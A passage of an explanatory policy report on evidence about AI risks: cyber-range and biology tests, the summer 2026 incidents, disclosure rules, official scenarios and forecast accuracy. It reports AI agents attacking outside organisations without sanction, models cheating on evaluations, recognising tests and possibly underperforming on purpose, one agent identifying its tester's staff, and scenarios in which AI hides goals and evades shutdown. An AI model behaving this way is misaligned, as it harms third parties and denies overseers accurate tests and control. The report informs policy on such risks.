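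The range has no defenders, and triggering an alarm has no consequences for the model. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as writing, "It was solved the first time we used it." GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 per GPT-6.2 Astra run. If capability doubles every four months, models become about 2.4 times as capable during the five months it takes to build a test, so testers have to design for models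 that do not exist yet.

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or a human helper could improve it. That is true of the models' skill, but they might do worse against a real company. The test network had no security staff, a major Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In September the security company Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra and found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", according to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Both results can be right, because the two organisations built different targets. A threshold that depends on the word "hardened" therefore needs a precise definition.

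The NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also expects models with publicly available weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) to match Astra's cyber skill during 2027. Anyone can run such models and strip out their safeguards, so governments can use the lag between closed and open models to estimate how long they have to prepare. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI measured the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI cautions that its measurement does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps as quickly.

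### When benchmark scores and laboratory results diverge

By late 2025 the evidence on biological risks looked as alarming as the evidence on cyberattacks. Leading models outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. AISI found that novices with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as novices with only the internet. But a plan is only one step towards making a virus.

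*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had access to leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' biological safety filters off. The other 76 had only the ordinary internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, each participant worked alone on tasks that model the production of a virus, including growing cells and assembling DNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the people who judged success did not know who had access to AI.

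Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, versus 55% in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

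AI helped most where people needed step-by-step instructions. It helped less with assembling DNA, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and the AI users' trust in the models fell over the eight weeks.

Hong and colleagues conclude that written tests overstated what AI added in practice, which is fair for the models they used. The trial does not show that AI is harmless, because so few people finished that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a true doubling of the completion rate. Newer models had also replaced the ones it tested by the time the paper came out in February 2026. According to Transformer, AISI's internal studies found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but outsiders cannot easily compare the two results until AISI publishes the details.

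For governments, the trial is most useful for showing what held novices back in 2025. They were still limited by the need for hands-on skill, equipment and materials, so controls on laboratory supplies and DNA orders were more valuable than benchmark scores alone would suggest. If many more people finished a repeat of the trial with newer models, that would be a much stronger warning than another record score on a written test.

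### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe and could deliberately underperform. For example, a model might hide a dangerous skill to improve its chances of release.

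Tests of skill are better at showing what a model can do than what it can't. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, but a model that fails may be incapable, short of resources or deliberately underperforming. Cheating, on the other hand, can inflate scores. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some of the successes may reflect a loophole in the test instead of the skill being tested.

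Behavioural tests can make AI models look either safer or more dangerous than they are in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared six models' responses to warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the usual fear is that models behave well only when someone is watching.

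The models' written reasoning suggests why. They mentioned being in a test in 57–84% of test cases, compared with 5–24% of real ones. Models that correctly guessed the test was about obeying warnings obeyed them 61% of the time, compared with only 23% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because the latter took the warnings for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched the test and real cases only approximately.

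A regulator cannot correct for models' awareness of being tested by marking results down by a fixed amount. It also needs evidence from real use, which normally only the developer holds. OpenAI reports that newer models spot artificial details more easily, so a test that is realistic enough for one generation may not be for the next.

### How the International AI Safety Report handles disputed evidence

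Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a shared scientific assessment of AI's safety risks. Over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The panel comments on technical points, but the writers decide what to include. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line. The AI report can therefore be finished faster and without diplomatic edits, but no government has to accept its findings.

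Bengio and colleagues separate risks with solid evidence, such as AI-generated fake media, from risks for which the evidence comes from laboratory studies, modelling or theory. They make no policy recommendations. Where experts disagree, they generally describe each position rather than averaging them. For example, they report that some economists expect new work to offset job losses, while others expect lower employment and wages. They leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cyberattacks. Their senior advisers include Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's economic effect is among the lowest, and Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity.

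The 2026 report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early risks locking in rules that don't work, and waiting for proof risks serious harm. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. The biology trial is a clear example, but it came out too late for the report, which covers evidence published before December 2025. The team published an interim update in October 2025 to shorten such delays.

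The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explained that some experts thought the worst risks were decades away, while others expected severe public dangers within a few years. A summary like this can be of little help to a minister unless it also gives the number of experts on each side, because a nine-to-one split would call for a different budget from an even one.

### The incidents of summer 2026

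In the summer of 2026, after these official warnings, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that versions of Claude had breached outside organisations. AISI then reported that, during one of its routine cyber tests, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, published in May 2024, listed humanity losing control of AI among the worst outcomes and called it possible without giving a probability. The 2025 edition repeated the warning and noted that experts disagreed about when it might happen.

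In December 2025, AISI reported early signs of autonomy only under tightly controlled conditions and no spontaneous harmful behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Two months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving. This was correct by their definition of loss of control, since people regained control in the summer incidents. But an official who read it in February would not have expected AI agents to attack outside organisations by July.

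Bengio and colleagues also noted that models increasingly found loopholes in evaluations. Their executive summary presented this mainly as a reason tests might miss dangerous capabilities. In the summer, a test itself caused harm. According to Kumari, OpenAI's models became fixated on solving a cybersecurity evaluation and went looking for information about it.

AISI came closest to warning of this. In March 2026 it published a set of tests for whether AI agents can break out of the isolated environments that researchers run them in. In April it reported that an agent in one of its environments had worked out which organisation was running it and identified a member of staff. AISI later had an incident of its own, so its findings had not led to tighter security at the institute quickly enough.

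Officials could have expressed the warning as a forecast, such as the chance that an AI agent under test would attack an outside organisation within 12 months. A low figure would have looked bad afterwards, but even a 10% chance might have persuaded laboratories to cut their test environments off from the internet, which the word "possible" did not prompt them to do.

Officials responded fairly quickly once the incidents were public. In an NCSC statement, chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse called for real-time oversight and warned that detecting incidents after the fact would not be enough. AISI changed the security of its evaluations, examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack, and built a simulation to measure how often models behave this way. The simulation lets testers track this unexpected behaviour from one model to the next, and GPT-6 Astra showed it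 more often than earlier OpenAI models.

The UK government promised in October to look at stronger protections and ways to report serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, objected that the plans contained "no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro. Reporting might apply only to the victims, such as operators of essential services. A hospital can report a break-in, but it may not know that an AI agent did it or why.

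### What governments can make developers reveal

The main regimes differ in what developers have to disclose and in what happens if they refuse.

| Regime | What developers must reveal | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents on request; for the most capable models, also risk assessments and serious incidents | Since August 2026 the European Commission can demand information, test models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
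| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and critical safety incidents within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework, and safety incidents within 72 hours | Fines |
| UK and US testing agreements | Access to models, often before release, on agreed terms | None; a company can decline |

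The EU has the strongest powers because the Commission can examine a model itself instead of relying on the developer's account. The EU presumes that a model belongs in the most capable group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That figure is easy to check but a poor guide to danger, since Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the main training run.

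California's definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A break-in that hurts nobody might not count, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Developers might therefore not have had to report several of the summer's incidents, although these were the kind of early sign that governments need. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, is broader and calls for developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

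Voluntary agreements give testers access to models before public release, which the laws mostly don't provide. AISI's findings on Mythos Preview depended on such access. But companies can withhold it, and ITPro's report that AISI had "once again" received pre-release access to major American models suggests that the arrangement had lapsed.

Testing before release also misses models that companies use only internally, such as Anthropic's three unreleased ones. California partly addresses this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developers write those summaries, so the state learns about a danger only if the company has looked for it.

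## How are scenarios of AI's future built?

Capability tests and incident reports describe existing AI systems, but a minister approving a power station or a training scheme needs some idea of how AI might develop by the 2030s. Foresight teams build scenarios by combining factors that will shape that future, such as how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how widely firms use it and whether governments cooperate. Several official teams have done this since 2023, and their scenarios differ largely because each team chose different factors to vary.

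### From 32 combinations to five

The best-documented example is the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which British officials wrote quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 after consulting more than 70 experts. The second edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), explains the method stage by stage.

The team first chose five critical uncertainties, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome and that nobody can now predict. These were how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each one, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On ownership, for example, a few companies might hold all the leading systems, or many might compete. This gives 2⁵, or 32, combinations.

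Some of the 32 futures make no sense, so the team tested each outcome against every other and discarded the futures that combined clashing outcomes. This is quicker than judging 32 whole futures. Suppose experts decide that people would never use AI everywhere if it were dangerously unsafe. That decision removes eight futures, because the other three uncertainties can combine in 2³ = 8 ways. Four such decisions, if each shares an outcome with the next, cut 32 to 13. The office also ended up with 13, though it may have reached that number in a different way.

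The invented decision in that example, though it sounds reasonable, would have removed the most dangerous scenario in the 2026 edition, in which rival countries rush unsafe AI into critical systems. The 2023 set had no similar scenario. On the office's scale from 1 to 5, every 2023 scenario that scored 1 or 2 for safety scored 3 or less for use. Either the elimination or the later vote could have dropped the combination of low safety and high use.

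Experts then voted on the 13 scenarios and kept the five they judged most diverse and informative. They did not vote on which scenarios were most likely.

Finally, the team wrote up each combination as a story about 2030. The stories leave out any new action by the UK government, so that departments can test their policies against them. A scenario could come true exactly as written only if ministers took no new action from 2023 to 2030, which the Government Office for Science calls implausible. In 2023 the office also left out any largely benign future, because most of its experts believed that good outcomes would require government action.

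### What the 2026 edition changed

The office published its second edition in June 2026, with help from AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The main change was to make labour displacement a sixth uncertainty. The first edition had included it under how widely people use AI, but one can change without the other. If one accountancy firm uses AI to take on twice as many clients and another uses it to dismiss half its staff, both have adopted AI, but only the second has displaced workers. Adding a sixth uncertainty also doubles the number of possible combinations to 64.

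The team rewrote the evidence behind every uncertainty, drawing on new research, workshops and advice from outside experts such as Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle. The team developed four of the five new scenarios from those of 2023. The office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, which is mostly favourable, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

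Scores in the two editions are hard to compare. In the new edition, a capability score of 1 means the slowest progress the office finds plausible, which would still produce systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. The scores are also approximate. Slow Burn, for example, gets 3 for access to AI models in the main text and 2 in an annex.

### Five futures for 2030

The Government Office for Science groups its scenarios by how far AI has advanced. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress has slowed, and AI beats people at a minority of mental tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches most people at most mental tasks. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all of them.

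| Scenario | Growth | Jobs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Minimal gain; a market correction in 2028 slows the economy for a time | Losses mainly among junior staff in a few sectors | Defences generally keep pace with attacks, but faked media erodes trust |
| Open Frontier | Considerable gain, very uneven across firms | Many layoffs in technology, finance and professional services; most people find other work, often for less pay | Attackers outpace defenders, and AI systems occasionally escape their operators' control |
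| Augmented Growth | A boom, with growth back at early-2000s rates | Stable unemployment and rising real wages | AI mostly does what its operators intend, and defences stop most large-scale attacks |
| Transformation Economy | Productivity soars, but growth falls | Unemployment at recession levels | Systems are generally safe, but serious misuse persists |
| Take-Off | As fast as in the post-war boom | Unemployment above recession levels | The leading AI hides its goals, resists control and runs critical systems |

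AI is equally capable in two of the scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but workers fare very differently. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and most firms use AI to produce more. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the workers they replace find new ones. If AI replaced 6% of British workers and only half found new jobs, unemployment would rise from 5% to about 8%, not far below its peak after the 2008 financial crisis. People without jobs spend less, and much of the profit goes to the two American companies that supply the leading systems, so higher productivity brings Britain little growth. An official who tracked only AI's capability could not tell which scenario was unfolding until the layoffs began.

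The office also compares AI adoption with that of older technologies. Firms adopt AI as fast as they adopted electricity in Slow Burn, the internet in Open Frontier and smartphones in Augmented Growth. The OECD economists used nearly the same three technologies to project productivity, so a finance ministry could borrow their numbers for the first three scenarios. The numbers would be rough, but the scenarios themselves contain few figures and mostly use words such as "considerable" and "substantial". In Augmented Growth, one of the few with a figure, the economy could expand by as much as a third during the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year.

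The OBR's central forecast, with its small gain from AI and falling unemployment, is closest to the Slow Burn scenario. Yet the Government Office for Science expects AI to become the main source of Britain's continued productivity growth. Both could be right if most of the gain comes after 2031. Otherwise, the budget depends on a forecast that assumes less growth from AI than the government's own scientists expect.

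### The OECD's four speeds of progress

OECD researchers Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) focused on AI's capabilities, the first link in the chain from AI to its effects. For *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, they reviewed the research and interviewed nine experts. The paper describes four broad classes of scenario, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. It was published in February 2026 and uses evidence available up to October 2025.

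The paper describes each class in two ways. The first uses the OECD's capability indicators, nine scales covering abilities from language to robotics, on which 5 means roughly human-level ability. Based on evidence from late 2024, the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. The second extrapolates trends in AI's 50% time horizon for several kinds of task, starting from measurements made in 2025. Each class has a different rule for how quickly the horizon doubles.

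| Class | Rule | Software task in mid-2030 | Computer-use task in mid-2030 | Indicator scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Task length stops at twice its 2025 level | 4 hours | 3 minutes | 2–3 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 3 hours | 2–4 |
| Progress continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | Over a month | 3–4 |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster | Over a month | Over a month | 4–5 |

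The days in the table appear to be 24-hour days. Four hours is twice the 2025 level, so the software trend starts at about two hours. Doubling every seven months, it reaches 576 hours, or 24 full days, after 57 months, in mid-2030. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than 14 weeks to do that much work, so an official who read "24 days" as one month's work would underestimate the projection by a factor of more than three.

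The extrapolations for computer use, meaning tasks such as finding and changing a file on screen, are even less useful for planning because the longest projected task length is at least 3,000 times the shortest. In 2025 AI could handle only very short computer tasks but was improving quickly, so a small change in the assumed pace greatly changes the projection after five years. Hobbs and colleagues used these trends mainly to make their scenarios more concrete.

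They also give reasons for and against each class. Progress could continue because developers can probably keep expanding training at the recent pace until about 2030, when a single training run might use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's did and draw about 6 gigawatts of power, compared with about 20 gigawatts for all US data centres today. Progress could slow because the newest training methods work best on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and may not carry over to other work. The paper also gives a precedent for each class. For example, passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound.

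Each class also has variants in which some abilities lag behind others. In the Digital-Only AI variant, systems improve quickly at screen work but remain poor at physical tasks. This would matter to a finance ministry, because the Baumol effect would be stronger if offices became far more productive while care homes and building sites did not.

The authors do not estimate growth or job losses, or say which class would be most dangerous. These omissions make the paper less useful on its own, but they keep disagreements about AI's abilities separate from disagreements about the economy.

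### The IMF's two speeds of diffusion

The IMF took the opposite approach at its December 2025 workshop. On the second day, participants assumed that AI's capabilities would advance rapidly for five years and considered only how fast AI might spread. In the slower scenario, which Barhoumi and colleagues call the baseline, regulation, infrastructure and habit hold firms back, and adoption is uneven. In the faster one, which they call runaway diffusion, automation spreads quickly through services and industry, and more of the job losses come early.

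Participants examined how each path would affect economies under current policies, then how governments might respond. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit, helped design and run the exercise. The discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids revealing who said what, so outsiders cannot tell whether a conclusion came from a central banker or an AI developer.

On both paths, productivity gains could be large but uneven, and richer countries would be better placed to benefit. Governments could collect less from wage taxes while spending more on social programs, especially if job-based schemes such as unemployment insurance stopped working well. Investors might also push up asset prices long before companies earned the expected profits, leaving the financial system exposed if investors changed their minds.

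A finding from the first day's talks complicates job forecasts because it suggests that two occupations with the same exposure to AI could move in opposite directions. According to Barhoumi and colleagues, Autor and Thompson (2025) distinguish between automating the expert part of a job and automating the routine part. Satellite navigation took over the hardest part of driving a taxi, knowing the streets, so more people could do the job. Employment rose while wages stagnated or fell. Proofreading software took over simple corrections and left the harder work, so there were fewer proofreaders, but those who remained earned more.

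Participants concluded that AI calls for more than the usual response to a new technology. They also concluded that governments' capacity to adapt taxes, benefits and financial supervision will limit how well countries cope. They recommended updating all three and giving central banks better tools for assessing the state of the economy when prices are a less reliable guide.

Scenario writers can save time by assuming rapid progress, because a finance ministry has less to prepare for if AI stalls. But this assumption leaves out futures in which even modest AI causes trouble. Both of Britain's slow-progress scenarios include a market correction in 2028. In one of them, Open Frontier, AI also leads to layoffs and serious attacks.

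The IMF's slower path covers a case missing from the British scenarios, in which very capable AI spreads slowly. Every British scenario with AI at least as capable as most people scores 4 or 5 for adoption. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that better AI leads to more use, though it accepts that law, cost or culture could prevent this. The missing case looks a lot like the present. In 2026, AI models broke into well-defended simulated networks, while only 18% of American firms were using AI at the end of 2025.

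### How far each exercise covers gains and dangers

| Exercise | What varies | What stays fixed | Gains covered | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | Capability, access, security, adoption, job losses, cooperation | UK government policy | Growth, wages, public services, science | Cyberattacks, misuse of science, loss of control, job losses, dependence on foreign suppliers |
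| Hobbs and colleagues, for the OECD | Capability | Which abilities improve fastest, except in the variants | None directly | None directly |
| Barhoumi and colleagues, for the IMF | Speed of adoption | Rapid progress in capability | Productivity | Lost tax revenue, inequality, financial instability |

Only the British set of scenarios combines economic gains with physical dangers, which matters because the two can arrive together. In Take-Off, the economy grows as fast as it did after the Second World War, while an AI system that nobody can check controls critical infrastructure. A treasury that looked only at the growth would welcome a future that a security service looking only at the AI would want to prevent.

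Other exercises focus on AI's dangers. The Canadian think tank CIGI worked on scenarios of AI's security risks with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Such exercises can examine an attack, or an AI's escape from human control, in more detail than a general set of scenarios can. But officials who start from security risks may overlook what a country loses by restricting AI.

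People may also find dangers easier to picture. When a research company asked members of the public about the scenarios for the 2023 edition, they found the risks more tangible than the opportunities and ranked safety above making AI more capable. The Government Office for Science warned that the exercise was small and quick, so it is weak evidence about public opinion. It still suggests that scenarios that leave out good futures, as the 2023 set did, may strengthen a tendency readers already have.

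### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Neither the UK office nor the OECD says how likely each scenario is, with good reason. A scenario describes many things happening together, and the more detail it contains, the less likely it is to come true in full. If a scenario had six outcomes, each with an 80% chance given that the earlier ones had happened, the whole scenario would have a 26% chance. At 50% each, it would have less than a 2% chance.

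The scenarios also overlap, and the real future could move from one into another, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. A minister who read that Take-Off had a 2% chance might skip it, although scenarios are partly meant to make her think about unlikely futures. The nine experts at the OECD had little confidence in their own predictions, so a precise figure would suggest they knew more than they did.

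The main argument for including probabilities is that officials judge likelihood anyway. For example, the Government Office for Science expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, which implies that Open Frontier, where many compete, is less likely than some other scenarios. When Britain's health department adapted the scenarios, it kept only the three with advanced AI. The IMF participants stressed that no single baseline future exists, but the name they gave their slower path suggests otherwise. These judgments may all be sensible, but without stated probabilities, no one can score them later.

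"Plausible" is also too vague for deciding how to spend money. One reader may take it to mean a 5% chance and another 50%, and a reader with no guidance may treat five scenarios as equally likely. Suppose a retraining scheme costs £1 billion now and would save £8 billion if something like Transformation Economy arrived, but nothing otherwise. On average, it would pay for itself if the chance of that were above 12.5%. An official who thinks the chance is 20% and one who thinks it is 50% can both support the scheme without agreeing on a number. But they do have to judge whether the chance is above 12.5%, and they can't do that from the scenario alone.

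Probabilities make more sense for simple, checkable outcomes than for whole scenarios. A forecaster can estimate the chance that British unemployment will pass 8% before 2031, and in 2031 anyone can check whether it did. It also makes sense to assign probabilities to the three capability levels behind the British scenarios, because the levels exclude one another and their chances can add up to 100%.

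The OECD came close to publishing its experts' probabilities for each scenario. Hobbs and colleagues report that the experts expected something between slowing and continued progress, though all of them thought a wide range possible. With little extra work, the OECD could have asked each expert for percentages and published all nine sets. Nine opinions would be weak evidence about AI in 2030, but they would show ministers how much the experts disagreed. The scenario descriptions could then leave out probabilities, and ministers would still have a reason to read about Take-Off.

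### What events have already overtaken

The OECD paper estimated that in its lowest class of scenarios, where progress stalls, AI in mid-2030 would complete software tasks about four hours long. By METR's measure, GPT-5 was already most of the way to that length before the paper was published, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached three times that length in the month of publication. Progress could still stall, but it would do so at a higher level than the OECD estimated. Hobbs and colleagues described a similar possibility, in which AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then levels off.

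AI's software skills are ahead of even the OECD's scenarios of accelerating progress. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes and a seven-month doubling time, the OECD's rule for accelerating progress gives about nine hours by May 2026, barely more than its rule for continued progress gives. METR's lower bound for Mythos Preview is 16 hours, nearly twice that. This does not show that AI is on course for human-level ability in everything, because software is one of the areas where AI improves fastest and nine months is a short test of a five-year projection.

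Slow Burn has a similar problem. Progress in that scenario slows only after 2028, yet by 2030 AI completes software tasks that take people only days. METR's figure of 16 hours is already two working days. If task length kept doubling every four months just until the start of 2028, it would pass 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. AI's software abilities in 2030 could therefore match the scenario only if progress slowed much sooner than it does there. The rest of the scenario, with unreliable systems, cautious firms and little growth, remains possible.

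The summer's incidents are harder to match to one scenario. The Government Office for Science published its scenarios in mid-June 2026, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The accidents in Slow Burn are much milder, with agents surprising their operators by deleting emails. In Open Frontier, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. But Augmented Growth also includes dangerous incidents, which push developers to make AI safer and allied governments to agree on common standards. Because the break-in fits both Open Frontier, where security is poor, and Augmented Growth, where it is very good, officials would learn more from watching how governments and developers respond.

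The gap between open and private models is a clearer sign. In the Transformation Economy scenario, freely available models trail the leading ones by about 18 months. The gap that AISI measured in cyber skills in mid-2026 was less than half as long and shrinking. If the gap keeps shrinking, Transformation Economy becomes less likely and Open Frontier more likely, whatever happens to AI's capabilities.

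## How accurate have forecasts and scenarios been?

Parts of the OECD's and Britain's scenarios became outdated within months, but a few misses are weak evidence about a method. Judging a method requires many forecasts, a rule for scoring them, and a simple baseline for comparison, such as a forecast that nothing will change.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually score yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the probability p that someone gave and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

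score = (p − o)²

If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to an event that then happens, her score is (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64. A 70% forecast would have scored 0.09, which is better because lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Tournaments average scores over many questions because events with a 20% chance do sometimes happen, so a single score means little.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to be honest, because lower scores are better and they expect the lowest score when they report the probability they believe. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 20% chance that British unemployment will pass 8% by 2031. If she says 20%, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. Saying 0% to sound confident would raise it to 0.20, and saying 50% to be cautious would raise it to 0.25.

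A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Calibration matters to anyone who uses probabilities to decide how to spend money. The retraining scheme in the previous section was worth funding if the chance of mass job losses was above 12.5%. If an adviser says "20%" about events that happen 5% of the time, an official who relies on those forecasts will fund schemes that lose money.

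A calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. In a country that has a recession one year in ten, someone who says 10% every year is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09. Someone who says 50% in the two riskiest years of each decade and 0% in the rest can also be calibrated, and has a better (lower) score of 0.05. Only the second forecaster helps a finance ministry decide when to act.

### What forecasters expected of AI in 2022

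In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI later achieved.

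| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam across dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The 2.3% forecast on the Olympiad question has a Brier score of about 0.95, nearly the worst possible. But the same advance in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one mistake than to four.

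By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had expected 0.60 million. The superforecasters' scepticism made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

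Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which the formulas predict well. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend line either. A ministry could cheaply get most of the benefit of combining forecasts by asking several forecasters, taking the median and reporting the trend beside it.

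### The expert panel

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Because LEAP can repeat its questions, anyone can see how opinions change and, later, whose were right.

The panel's experts have also underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. Late in 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented on the post that 33% was five problems out of 15. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five about one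 time in 20, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

A second case does not depend on such a small sample. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) records that METR credited Claude Mythos Preview with 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The median expert expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, or about six months at the pace the UK AI Security Institute had estimated.

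Experts have revised their views only slightly. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The panel's averages also hide wide disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from differences between people, and the rest from each person's own uncertainty.

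An early question in the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey asked panellists how many of their colleagues would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress by 2030. The institute reported the answers as if they were probabilities, but someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose the description of rapid progress may think there is almost no chance that most of them will. The institute revised its report after critics, including the blogger titotal, explained the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

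### Dates for general AI

Forecasts of general AI, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, are harder to assess because nobody can score them until it arrives or the forecast date passes. In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it did arrive, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

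The experts' forecasts imply that general AI is as likely as not to arrive by around 2057. Their median year of 2050 is earlier because it leaves out the 20% chance that general AI does not arrive this century. If it does arrive this century, they put the chance at 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065. Even odds overall require that chance to reach 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, which happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065.

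The panel's definition of general AI also makes its forecast date later, because the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every professional occupation, for at most five times the professional's cost. A ministry would see large effects on jobs long before AI met that standard.

On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post forecasts, the expected date for a first general AI system moved decades earlier in the early 2020s, then later again in 2025. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also moved its dates later. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how AI might escape human control within a few years. Its dated claims make it easier to check than the official scenarios.

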